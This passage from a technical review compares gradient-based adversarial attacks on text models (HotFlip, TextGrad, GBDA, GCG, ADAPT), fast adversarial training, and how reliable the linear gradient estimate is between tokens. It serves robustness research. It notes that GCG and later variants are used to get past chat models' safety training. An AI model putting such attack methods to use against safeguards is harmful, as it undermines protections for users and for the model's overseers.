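The projection adds the same number to every entry, here 0.10, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The added number is the one that makes the final entries sum to 1.

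The update reduces the probability of b, the word that one-shot substitution picked, to almost zero. The gradient at a still favours b, but the draws also include b itself, where the gradient points strongly back towards a. The next update has no draws of b, so it raises b's probability to 0.28. After four updates, c has a probability of 0.94.

TextGrad always computes these gradients at real words and multiplies them by the embeddings of other real words. For a drawn text, the derivative for candidate j is g · e_j, the same quantity that HotFlip ranks by at a single position. Each update therefore averages 20 sets of estimates for full word swaps, taken from different starting texts. The linear estimate still has to hold over the full distance between two words, but changing the probabilities in small steps lets the attack combine estimates from many texts before it chooses a word.

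### TextGrad against HotFlip and a greedy search

Hou and colleagues tested TextGrad on SST-2, AG News and three sentence-pair datasets, MNLI, RTE and QNLI. The victims were classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they included HotFlip in the comparison, and they gave it the same kind of candidates as TextGrad. They also gave this kind of candidates to a greedy search that uses no gradients. It works through the words in order of importance and tests substitutes by running the model. Each attack could change up to 25% of a text.

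These are the success rates against BERT.

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.07 | 54.44 | 45.51 | 48.07 | 49.27 |
| Greedy search | 87.79 | 88.17 | 60.67 | 67.95 | 60.35 |
| TextGrad | 93.51 | 94.08 | 71.91 | 70.48 | 74.51 |
| TextGrad without restarts | 90.27 | 91.90 | 67.42 | 65.26 | 68.87 |
| TextGrad without restarts or sampling | 78.30 | 85.44 | 58.99 | 55.05 | 54.23 |

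HotFlip's result on SST-2 counts against the linear estimate. An exact search over the candidates, which the original HotFlip paper lacked, succeeds on 88% of texts, while HotFlip succeeds on 56%. The gap is much larger on RoBERTa (91% against 23%) and ALBERT (88% against 18%). HotFlip therefore missed many good substitutes that were among the candidates. It is less certain how much of this is due to the gradient, because Hou and colleagues don't give HotFlip's beam width or say whether it checked its candidates.

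The greedy search also makes full jumps, yet it comes within 2.5 points of the version of TextGrad without restarts on SST-2 and beats it on QNLI. Measuring the true loss therefore makes up most of HotFlip's shortfall without small steps. Without sampling or restarts, TextGrad falls below the greedy search on all five datasets, though Hou and colleagues don't explain what replaces the sampling in that version.

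A tighter budget comes closer to isolating a single swap. When attacks could change at most 5% of the words, or one word in a sentence of 20, HotFlip succeeded on 9.26% of SST-2 texts, the greedy search on 18.04% and TextGrad on 31.56%. If all three had the same swaps available, HotFlip found a working swap for fewer than a third of the texts that TextGrad attacked successfully. Where only one word can be swapped, interactions between swaps can't explain this gap.

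But TextGrad takes far more computation. For a 20-word sentence and a budget of 25%, a greedy HotFlip search needs five gradients, while TextGrad needs 400 before any restart. By the earlier rule of thumb, 400 gradients take about as much computation as 1,200 forward passes. Trying every possible single swap would take at most 20 × 50 = 1,000 forward passes, so for one-word attacks on short sentences, exhaustive search takes less computation than TextGrad and always finds a successful swap if one exists.

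Hou and colleagues also varied the number of iterations. More iterations raised the success rate, and five were enough to beat the best query-based attack on every dataset. Like the step cap in T-PGD, this test doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing the gradient. Stopping TextGrad after one iteration wouldn't be a fair one-step test, because the step would be only 0.8 long. A fair test would use one averaged gradient, try several longer steps along it, and draw the same number of texts with the same restarts. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report such a test.

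On text quality, TextGrad's attacks on BERT with SST-2 had an average perplexity of 266, compared with 278 for HotFlip, 314 for GBDA and 428 for the greedy search. This measure is biased in TextGrad's favour, because TextGrad's final choice favours text with low perplexity under GPT-2, and the reported perplexities came from a larger GPT-2.

TextGrad did less well in a human evaluation. Four people labelled 100 SST-2 sentences altered by TextGrad and 100 altered by BAE-R, which also takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Their labels matched the original ones 43.5% of the time for TextGrad and 39.75% for BAE-R, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of TextGrad's successful attacks must therefore have changed or obscured the sentiment, despite the antonym filter and the fluency term.

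### When the mixture works but no word does

Suppose we remove c from the worked example, leaving only a and b. The loss is 0 at a and −3 at b, so neither word helps the attacker. But a mixture of two-thirds a and one-third b lies at (1, 0), where the loss is 1. An attack that optimises the mixture would settle there and appear to make progress, but each draw from the mixture would still return either a or b.

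Computing the gradients at real words doesn't fix this. With those weights, the average of the gradients at a and b is (0, 1), which gives both words a score of zero, so on average TextGrad would not move. In this example, only the forward check at the end reveals the failure.

GBDA and TextGrad draw each word independently, which causes another problem when there are mixtures at several positions. If "not bad" and "quite good" both fool a classifier, an attack might give each of the four words a probability of one half. Half of its draws would then be "not good" or "quite bad", which may not fool the classifier.

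In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) address the same gap in a defence. Their method, ASCC, trains a classifier to withstand the worst mixture of each word's synonyms. They note that a mixture with more than one non-zero weight very probably matches no real substitute, so they penalise its entropy, −Σ w ln w. The entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and 1.10 when three words share it equally. In one test, raising the weight on this penalty from 0 to 15 raised the trained classifier's accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 78.3%. Training on mixtures close to a single word apparently prepared the classifier much better for attacks with real words, but under a genetic-algorithm attack the gain was only one point.

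Hou and colleagues later attacked a BERT classifier trained with ASCC on SST-2. GBDA, which computes its gradients at mixtures, succeeded on only 27.71% of texts, down from 85.70% on ordinary BERT. HotFlip and TextGrad, which compute theirs at real words, succeeded on 61.55% and 92.00%, about as often as on ordinary BERT or slightly more. The training seems to have made mixtures harmless while leaving real words dangerous, since all three attacks should have done worse if it had simply made gradients useless. On RTE, GBDA's success rate also fell the most, from 68.20% to 34.70%, but HotFlip's fell too, to 33.73%.

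An experimenter could easily measure the gap directly by comparing the attack loss at each optimised mixture with the average loss of the texts drawn from it. Neither the GBDA paper nor the TextGrad paper reports this comparison.

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) perturbs the embeddings themselves, as T-PGD does, but maps them back only to words on a short list. Each word's list has about 12 candidates on average, drawn from typos, WordNet synonyms and words that BERT represents similarly in context. For up to 100 steps, the attack updates the perturbation, adds it to the original embedding and picks the nearest listed word. It keeps the perturbation between steps and penalises its length to keep the result near the original embedding. Against BERT on Yelp, SemAttack succeeded 97.6% of the time and changed 4.3% of the words, while HotFlip succeeded 71.5% of the time and changed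 14.9%. But the same optimiser succeeded only 42.4% of the time with typos alone, so the choice of candidates can matter more than the difference between the two attacks. It also isn't clear where SemAttack computes its gradients, because the published loss scores the decoded text and an ordinary gradient can't pass through the choice of a nearest word.

### Recent uses

GBDA is still used as a baseline. *SPARTA* (2025) adapts it to models that mark the part of an image described by a text query. Tuning it for that task took about 31 hours on 24 A100 GPUs. *SPARTA* also notes that GBDA can only replace tokens and has no simple extension to insertions and deletions, a limit that Guo and colleagues had already acknowledged.

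Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use the same kind of mixture, without the noise, to study FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment. Their test of linearisation error compares the predicted and actual changes in the classifier's score. When the original word's score in the mixture was 20, which gave it 99.994% of the weight, the linear estimate held along the worst-case direction only for distances far shorter than the distance to any real paraphrase. For this test they lowered the word's score to 10, which gives it 42% of the weight.

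The softmax causes this problem, so it would arise even if FinBERT were perfectly linear in its embeddings. When nearly all the weight is on one word, changing the scores barely alters the weights at first, then alters them quickly. An attack on the scores therefore needs many updates, or very large ones, whatever the shape of the classifier's loss, so GBDA's 100 updates aren't by themselves evidence that the loss curves between words. The FinBERT test also moves along combinations of 32 random directions in the scores, rather than from one word to another. It could show how far a linear estimate stays accurate in those directions, but not how large the error is for a swap that HotFlip would make.

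## Fast Adversarial Training: one step against many within a small radius

A text attack must produce real words, so comparisons between attacks mix the effect of small steps with the effects of decoders, candidate lists and random draws. A defender can instead train the model directly on perturbed embeddings, as Zhu and colleagues do. This requires no decoding, so one gradient step can be compared directly with several.

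In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) compared single-step and multi-step gradient perturbations of BERT's embeddings on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. They counted how many entries had the same sign in both perturbations. The signs matched on more than 90% of the entries in an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, and the agreement was higher still in a BERT trained with PGD. They conclude that the extra steps are redundant for training.

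The paper doesn't give the radius, step size or number of steps for this measurement. In the training experiments, the single step has a length of 0.2, and the PGD baseline takes five steps of unstated length. If those five steps totaled 0.2, each would be 0.04 long. These are Euclidean lengths over the whole text. IMDB reviews average 268 words, so if a step of 0.2 moved every word equally far, each would move 0.2/√268, or about 0.012.

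### What 90% agreement means

Two unrelated perturbations would agree on half of their signs by chance. If the entries of the two perturbations are jointly Gaussian and the angle between the perturbations is φ, then

share of matching signs = 1 − φ/π

An agreement of 90% therefore corresponds to an angle of 0.1π, or 18°, and a cosine of about 0.95. On a linear loss, a perturbation 18° off the gradient would raise the loss about 95% as much as one of the same length along the gradient. Real gradients may have a few very large entries, and the conversion then fails because counting signs gives every entry equal weight.

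Chance may also be too low a baseline. If both attacks start from the same point, the first of the five steps goes in the same direction as the single step. Even if the other four went in directions unrelated to it and to each other, the sum of the five would have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the first, and about 65% of the signs would match.

The sum also does not show how far the gradient has turned by the last step. If the gradient turned steadily by 9° per step, the five-step perturbation would be 18° from the first gradient, but the fifth gradient would be 36° from it. So 90% agreement is compatible with a fair amount of curvature, even within this small radius.

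A bigger limitation is that the measurement compares directions, not losses. Both attacks divide the gradient by its length, so the comparison can't detect a gradient that grows along the way. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the classifier's margin for the correct label, and a perturbation lowers m from 4 to 0 in a straight line. The gradient never changes direction, so the signs agree perfectly, but the linear estimate predicts that the loss will rise by 0.07 when it actually rises by 0.68. Also, neither attack jumps to another token, so the 90% figure isn't direct evidence about word substitution.

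### Training with one step and with many

After one-step training, BERT kept 70.8% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 26.3% after PGD training and 24.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The one-step model trained for 30 epochs and the PGD model for 10. For each training text, an epoch takes two backward passes with one-step training and six with five-step PGD, including one to update the weights, so both methods use 60 passes in total. The comparison is therefore fair for a fixed amount of computation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because there is no 30-epoch PGD run and the PGD figures come from another paper.

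The one-step method also starts each perturbation in the direction it found for the same text in the previous epoch. Yang and colleagues found that these directions matched on 77% to 97% of entries from one epoch to the next, although the weights had changed. Accuracy was still 67.3% with random starts, so this starting point isn't the main reason for the lead.

Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, found the opposite, with 20 steps doing better than one in most of their experiments, at radii between 0.1 and 0.4. They were studying how well BERT's syntactic abilities survive fine-tuning, not its resistance to attacks. In one test they shuffled the words of sentences that the model had to classify as subjective or objective. Accuracy fell to 81.2% for ordinary BERT, 77.7% after one-step training and 72.6% after 20-step training. They treat a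 larger fall as a good sign, because a model that uses syntax should do worse when the word order is lost.

However, their published algorithm puts the single step at a disadvantage unrelated to curvature. It starts from the same kind of random noise as T-PGD, but divides it by the square root of the text's length. With 768 numbers per token, this gives noise about 16ε long. The one-step version adds a gradient step of length ε and shrinks the total back to ε. The result is nearly all noise, and its cosine with the gradient is about 0.06. With 20 steps of 0.2ε, the gradient gradually replaces the noise, so the longer attack would be much stronger even on a perfectly linear loss. If "length" means the number of entries rather than tokens, the cosine is about 0.87 and the disadvantage is smaller. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang acknowledge that the noise can start outside the permitted region, but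 say it worked well in practice.

### The largest error within a radius

Qin and colleagues measure linearity in a way that does deal with losses. For a loss ℓ, an input x and a radius ε, the maximum linearisation error is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

This limits how far a single step can fall short of the best attack in the ball. The step goes to the point where the linear estimate of the rise in loss is highest, at a value E. The true rise there is at least E − γ, and no point in the ball can give a rise of more than E + γ, so the best attack raises the loss by at most 2γ more than the single step does. If the gradient is the same throughout the ball, γ is zero and one step finds the optimum. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) also gives this condition.

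Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each pixel allowed to move by 8 levels out of 255. γ was around 10 in networks trained against one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 in networks trained against four or more. When γ is 0.1, the best attack can add at most 0.2 to the loss that a single step reaches, which lowers the probability of the correct label by at most 18%. When γ is 10, the bound is too loose to be useful. γ is a maximum, and they searched for it with 50 gradient steps, so the true values could be higher.

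A simpler check is to run both attacks and compare their success rates, which should be similar if the loss is close to linear. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) did this on CIFAR-10. As training went on, the ten-step attack came to succeed much more often than the one-step attack, including on a model trained with ten-step PGD. The same check on BERT's embeddings would have been more useful than the count of signs.

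The higher agreement in PGD-trained BERT has a parallel in image models. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured the local linearity error of a Swin Transformer, an image model built on the same kind of attention layers as BERT, on 10,000 ImageNet images. Robust training lowered the average error about a hundredfold. However, the test used random perturbations, which may overstate linearity.

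### Why one-step training can suddenly fail

Training against one-step attacks can also destroy the linearity it relies on. *Fast is better than free* (2020) coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a failure in which accuracy under PGD on the training data suddenly drops to zero. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a case at around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, but testing only with FGSM, the one-step attack, would have shown a large improvement, from 43.5% to 86.7%.

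Training on one-step attacks lowers the loss at the edge of the permitted region, where the single step lands, but doesn't penalise a high loss halfway there. So the network can learn a loss that rises and then falls before the edge, like the line from a to b in the worked example. PGD takes smaller steps and stops at the peak that the single step jumps over.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) observed this shape directly in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*. When each pixel could change by up to 8 levels, a network trained with steps of 10 levels did not collapse, but one trained with steps of 14 did. The loss first became highest in the middle of the permitted region for the images with the largest gradients. Taking shorter steps on those images prevented the collapse.

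The gradient at the starting point can also become misleading. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, found that networks trained on single steps often resisted gradient-based attacks but had no resistance to attacks that don't use gradients. Small irregularities in the loss around the original image hide the direction in which it really rises.

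One remedy is to penalise non-linearity during training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) does this by adding the linearisation error at the one-step point to the training loss. However, in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) found with a simple network that high linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. So a network that hasn't collapsed could still have a strongly curved loss.

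This matters for BERT because Yang and colleagues report the 90% agreement only for models trained ordinarily or with PGD, not for models trained with their own single-step method, where a collapse would show up. A full collapse seems unlikely, because TextFooler doesn't use gradients and so hidden gradients can't explain the 70.8%. Accuracy under GBDA, which uses gradients, also rose from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB. But the paper doesn't test the trained model with a many-step attack inside the training radius.

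### How far away is the next token?

Suppose one step is enough within a radius r. If a swap changes only one token, its length over the whole text is the distance D between the old and new embeddings, so the swap lies within the radius when D ≤ r. Several swaps together lie within it when √(D₁² + D₂² + …) ≤ r.

Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, report that BERT's token embeddings are less than 2 apart on average. One of their privacy experiments also gives a lower limit on the distance. They added random noise with an average length of 4.4 to each token's embedding and looked up the nearest real token. About 95% of the tokens came back unchanged, even though the noise was more than twice as long as the average distance between tokens. The nearest token changes only if the noise carries the vector past the midpoint between two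 tokens, and random noise spreads over all 768 dimensions, so its typical size in any one direction is only 4.4/√768, or 0.16.

If a token had a neighbour 0.2 away, the noise would carry it past the midpoint, at 0.1, about 26% of the time. With an overall error rate of 5%, at most 19% of the tokens in the test can have had a neighbour that close. So for at least four tokens in five, even the shortest swap is longer than the 0.2 used in one-step training.

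The shortest swaps probably aren't the useful ones. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that the smallest possible shift in a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB usually came from replacing punctuation or numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures distance in BERT-tiny, a much smaller version of BERT, by the largest change in any single coordinate. By this measure, the closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106, compared with perturbation radii of 0.001 to 0.002. Euclidean distances between the same tokens are at least as large and can be several times larger.

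For more recent language models, researchers often set a separate Euclidean limit for each token. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) used ten attack steps and limits of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding, on models including Gemma, Mistral-7B and Llama 2. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used the same range and number of steps on GPT-2 Small.

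| Work | Model | Quantity | How measured | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | BERT | training radius | Euclidean, whole text | 0.2 |
| Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang | BERT | training radius | Euclidean, whole text | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Qu and colleagues | BERT | average distance between tokens | Euclidean, one token | below 2 |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | BERT-tiny | perturbation radius | largest coordinate | 0.001 to 0.002 |
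| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | BERT-tiny | median distance to nearest token | largest coordinate | 0.106 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters | training radius | Euclidean, each token | 0.05 to 0.1 of average embedding length |

Two embeddings of equal length R are within 0.1R of each other only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995. HotFlip's rule for word swaps allowed distances of up to 0.63R, more than six times the largest of these limits.

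Comparing the total lengths of the perturbations can hide this. If each token in a 100-token prompt moves 0.1R, the whole perturbation has length √100 × 0.1R = R. That is longer than the HotFlip swap, although each token has stayed close to where it began.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on small perturbations made models more resistant to attacks that use real tokens. The training evidently changes how the model behaves well outside the radius, but this doesn't show that a gradient at the original token is accurate that far away.

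### When a single gradient is enough for a swap

Even inside the radius, the linear estimate can rank two word swaps in the wrong order. If its error can be as large as γ for each swap, the ranking is certain to be right only when the two estimates differ by more than 2γ, and two good candidates may well be closer than that.

The gradient that turns by 9° per step can be used to estimate roughly where the linear estimate fails outside the radius. With steps of 0.04, it turns 36° over a distance of 0.16. If its length stays constant, the gradient changes by 0.62 of that length, or 3.9 times its length per unit of distance. At that curvature, the second-order error could exceed the largest possible first-order estimate for swaps longer than about 0.52. For a swap with a cosine of 0.3 to the gradient, the limit would be about 0.16. The curvature in the direction of a real swap could be much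 lower, but 90% agreement within 0.2 doesn't rule out curvature this high.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) computes curvature in embedding space for a different purpose. It uses second derivatives with respect to the input embeddings to score how much each token contributes to a language model's output. One of its approximations assumes that the second-order terms linking different tokens are negligible, but those terms matter when an attack swaps several words at once.

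*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) gives more direct evidence of the gap between small perturbations and real tokens. Its attack on the reasoning model R1-Llama optimises an embedding without requiring it to match any token. When the researchers replaced the optimised embedding with the nearest real tokens, the attack loss typically returned to its level before the optimisation. The distance to those tokens was often larger than the perturbation the attack could tolerate.

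## ADAPT: testing the gradient's ranking in a language model

A direct test of the linear estimate is to rank tokens for a real prompt by the estimate, then run the model to see which ones help. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) did this on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The goal was to find short prompts that strongly activate one chosen feature inside the model, not to make it give a wrong answer. But one of the searches studied, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), descends from HotFlip and ranks tokens in the same way.

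### How GCG searches

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 to test the safety training of chat models, but the search can raise or lower any differentiable quantity that a model computes. It starts from an arbitrary string of tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the string.
2. At each position, rank the vocabulary by the first-order estimate and shortlist the best k tokens.
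3. Draw B candidate texts at random, each of which replaces one token with another from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all B candidates and continue from the one with the best true loss.

GCG computes a new gradient in every round, but each move is still a full jump from one token to another, and only the new text carries over to the next round. GCG differs from the original HotFlip mainly in its last step, which checks candidates with a forward pass.

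Because step 3 draws tokens from the shortlist at random, the token ranked first is as likely to be checked as the token ranked 256th. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose the shortlist, a small part of the vocabulary, and the order within it doesn't matter.

The check can also make up for a poor shortlist. Suppose 1% of all possible swaps would improve the loss, and 5% of the shortlisted ones would. The estimate is then wrong for 19 out of 20 shortlisted tokens. The table shows the chance that a round finds at least one improvement.

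| Share of swaps that help | 32 checks | 128 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random tokens) | 28% | 72% | 99% |
| 5% (shortlisted tokens) | 81% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Even with this bad estimate, GCG almost always finds an improvement in 128 checks. Random tokens do so nearly as often in 500 checks, though the improvement may not be large. A high success rate for GCG is therefore weak evidence that the loss is close to linear between tokens.

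Computing the gradient also accounts for about 2% of the total computation. By the earlier rule of thumb, it takes about as much as three forward passes, and the 128 checks take one each.

### Where the improvements ranked

The features in the test come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large set. The autoencoders Cardoso and colleagues used have about 16,000 directions each. One of the features responds to text about Marvel films, another to the token "syn" and its spelling variants. The search tries to maximise a feature's activation at the last token of the prompt, so the loss is the negative of that activation.

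They first ran GCG on 486 features from six layers of the model. For each feature it optimised six prompts of ten tokens in parallel for 50 rounds, with k = 512 and 32 candidates per round. For the ranking test they chose 50 of these features, from easy to hard, and took the most and least successful of the six prompts for each. They then went back over the versions that each prompt had passed through during the search and generated two new sets of candidates:

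- 64 candidates came from GCG's own procedure, with the shortlist widened to the top 1,024 tokens.
- 64 candidates came from the model's own predictions of which token was likely at that position, without using the gradient.

For each candidate that raised the activation, they recorded where its new token stood in the gradient's ranking. The improvements from GCG's procedure came almost evenly from all parts of the shortlist. A token near rank 1,000 was about as likely to help as one near the top. If the estimate were accurate, most of the improvements would have come from the top.

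The gains were less evenly spread, with the best-ranked tokens accounting for a disproportionate share of the total. Suppose, for example, that the top and bottom of the shortlist each contain ten improvements. At the bottom, all ten raise the activation by 1, while at the top, nine raise it by 1 and one raises it by 20. The total gain is then 10 at the bottom and 29 at the top. GCG would pick the token that raises the activation by 20 if it happened to draw it, so a few very good tokens near the top can make the ranking worthwhile.

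The count may also understate the gradient's value, because it gives a negligible gain the same weight as a large one. If a prompt barely activates the feature, changing it could raise the activation slightly by chance, and such gains would occur at every rank. The total gain is probably the better measure.

The gradient can still be useful when the count is almost flat. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the top 1,024 are the best-ranked 0.4%. A ranking can fail to sort these tokens among themselves and still separate them from the other 99.6%. Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and in that sample the better-ranked ranges contained more improvements.

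### The tokens that the shortlist leaves out

A forward check can only correct the estimate for tokens that reach the shortlist. The candidates from the model's own predictions suggest what GCG misses. Many of their improvements ranked near the top, but others ranked in the middle, and another cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. GCG would never have tested the tokens in that cluster, because the estimate ranked them among the worst choices.

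The gradient's shortlist and the uniform draws both give every token in their range the same chance, so the number of improvements at each rank reflects how often tokens there help. This isn't true of the language model's predictions, which often include punctuation, so punctuation will supply many of the candidates. Suppose 1,000 candidates come from the bottom ranks and 50 of them help, while 200 come from the top and 40 help. The bottom ranks then have more improvements, but a success rate of only 5%, compared with 20% at the top. Cardoso and colleagues give the ranks of the improvements but not of all the candidates, so we can't calculate these rates. The cluster shows that the gradient ranks some useful tokens too low, but not that a low-ranked token is likely to help.

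They don't explain why the gradient undervalues punctuation. Distance could be a factor, since the estimate depends on it, but they don't report how far each new token was from the one it replaced. The test therefore doesn't show whether the estimate gets worse with distance, which is the main claim in the argument for small steps. They already had the gradient and the true change in activation for every candidate, so they could have sorted the errors by the distance between the two embeddings without running the model again.

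The objective also differs from a classifier's loss. Some features respond to only one token in the vocabulary, and Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for it to looking for a needle in a haystack. The gradient at an unrelated token may not help identify that token. A classifier usually draws on many words in a text, so its loss may be smoother, and the gradient's ranking could be better than in this test.

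### GCG against a search without gradients

Cardoso and colleagues also compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients. BEAST builds prompts one token at a time, sampling each new token from the model's predictions and keeping the 128 best prompts at each step. GCG reached a higher activation on 56.4% of the 486 features and BEAST on 43.6%. BEAST tested up to 128 × 32 × 10 = 40,960 prompts per feature, many of them shorter than ten tokens. GCG tested 9,600, assuming it tried 32 candidates per round for each of the six prompts.

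GCG did better on features in the early layers and BEAST on those in the last ones. We would expect this if GCG's linear estimate became less accurate with depth, because more of the network lies between the embedding and a late feature. But late layers also prepare the model's next prediction, which could favour BEAST because it builds its prompts from those predictions.

GCG's results also vary considerably with its random draws. In another test, on 50 mostly difficult features, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt. The best and worst final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation the feature reached on ordinary text. A single GCG run is therefore an unreliable measure of what full jumps can achieve.

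Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, starts from the results of a beam search. In about half of its rounds it uses swaps ranked by the gradient, and in the rest it uses swaps drawn from the model's predictions, which lets it try tokens that the gradient would exclude. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%. It also starts from better prompts than GCG and keeps several groups of prompts apart so that they don't all converge on the same text. Cardoso and colleagues don't report a version without the gradient swaps, so it's unknown how much of the improvement comes from the gradient.

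### Correcting the ranking for distance

Like any ranking by dot product, GCG's is biased towards distant tokens. Two later methods, both aimed mainly at getting past safety training, try to correct this bias. Faster-GCG adds a term to the estimate for the distance between the old and new tokens. TAO-Attack first prioritizes candidates that lie in the gradient's direction, then considers the size of the move.

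Both ideas would help in the worked example. If the attacker lowers each estimate by w times the word's distance, the distant word b scores 6 − 3w and the nearby word c scores 3 − 1.41w, so c ranks first whenever w is above 1.89. Ranking by direction alone, as AdvGen does with the cosine, also puts c first.

The right value of w, like the step length in the nearest-word rule, depends on how sharply the loss curves. GCG needs the correction less than one-shot substitution does, because it would still find c if both words were on the shortlist. The correction matters most when distant tokens keep a good nearby one off the shortlist.

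### Ten random tokens against ten chosen ones

The most basic control for GCG is a search that picks tokens at random. Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, used one on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models. Both GCG and the random search add ten tokens to the end of a text. The random search replaces all ten with new random tokens at each attempt until the classifier makes a mistake or the budget runs out. In the later experiments, the random search had 1,280 attempts. On three of the six tasks, GCG had ten rounds of 128 checks, also 1,280 in total, so the two budgets were almost equal. On the other three, GCG had only two rounds.

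Howe and colleagues describe GCG as the stronger attack. In an early experiment, they trained classifiers for ten rounds on texts with random suffixes and then attacked them with GCG. Against models with fewer than 100 million parameters, GCG still succeeded at least about 70% of the time. Against larger models, its success rate fell below 25% after only four rounds of training. A later version of the paper reports instead that smaller models gain more from this training than larger ones. In either case, a model can learn to withstand random suffixes and remain vulnerable to those that GCG finds.

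In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same two attacks on newer classifiers and published exact figures. They attacked 100 texts per task. GCG again had ten rounds of 128 checks, but the random attack had only 500 attempts. These are the success rates against classifiers with no defence.

| Classifier | Task | Random tokens | GCG |
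|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IMDB film reviews | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | IMDB film reviews | 98% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | IMDB film reviews | 73% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Enron emails (spam or not) | 55% | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4B | PasswordMatch | 92% | 92% |

In three of the five rows, random tokens do about as well as the gradient. PasswordMatch, the task of checking whether two strings are identical, can't show which attack is better. He and colleagues count a success only if the classifier was right before the attack, and its accuracy on clean texts was also 92%, so both attacks seem to have fooled it on every text they could. The inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten more changes them a lot.

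The spam task is more informative, but GCG had 2.56 times as many checks there as the random attack, which could explain part of its lead. The classifier was right on 99% of the clean texts, and the random attack fooled it on 55%, so about 44% of the texts that it could have attacked survived 500 checks. If all texts were equally hard to attack, 0.44 to the power of 2.56, or about 12%, would survive 1,280 checks, and the random attack's success rate would be about 87%. Real texts vary in difficulty and the survivors tend to be the harder ones, so 87% is the most we should expect. GCG's 96% is at least nine points higher. With only 100 texts, that lead is about twice its standard error.

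Even this remaining lead can't be attributed to the gradient alone, because GCG changes one token at a time and builds on its best text so far, while the random attack starts again with ten new tokens at each attempt. A better control would be GCG with a random shortlist, still changing one token at a time, running the same number of checks and keeping the best text, so that only the ranking differed.

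Defences sometimes widened the gap between GCG and random tokens and sometimes narrowed it. After R2D2, which trains a model on a growing collection of GCG attacks, random tokens fooled the Llama classifier on 8% of IMDB texts and GCG on 58%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 50. On the spam task, the same defence cut the gap from 41 points to 8, because GCG succeeded on only 11% of the texts. When a defence stops random tokens but not GCG, the gradient can make a larger difference, although GCG's extra checks may also matter more.

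Random tokens did better than GCG in one case, the Qwen classifier with He and colleagues' own defence, which trains a classifier against small perturbations of its hidden layers. Random tokens succeeded on 38% of the texts and GCG on only 26%, although GCG had more than twice as many checks. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes cover a broader range of changes, less aligned with the gradient, than the perturbations used in training. The training may also have made the gradient less informative, as happened in the image networks that Schwinn and colleagues studied. The difference of 12 points is slightly less than two standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance.

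### What the check adds on GPT-2

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the gradient's ranking from the check made by running the model. The researchers changed tokens in 300 Wikipedia passages to make the text as hard as possible for a language model to predict. Their HotFlip-style attack chooses positions at random. At each position, it shortlists the 50 tokens with the highest first-order estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the best one if it raises the loss. When the attack selects 30% of positions, a 128-token passage has 38 of them and needs 1,900 checks.

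For comparison, they put one random token in each position the attack had changed. They also varied the length of the shortlist. These are the average losses for GPT-2 at the 30% rate.

| Replacement tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.92 |
| One random token, no check | 8.52 |
| Top-ranked token, kept only if it raises the loss | 8.91 |
| Best of the top 50 | 11.03 |
| Best of the top 100 | 11.65 |

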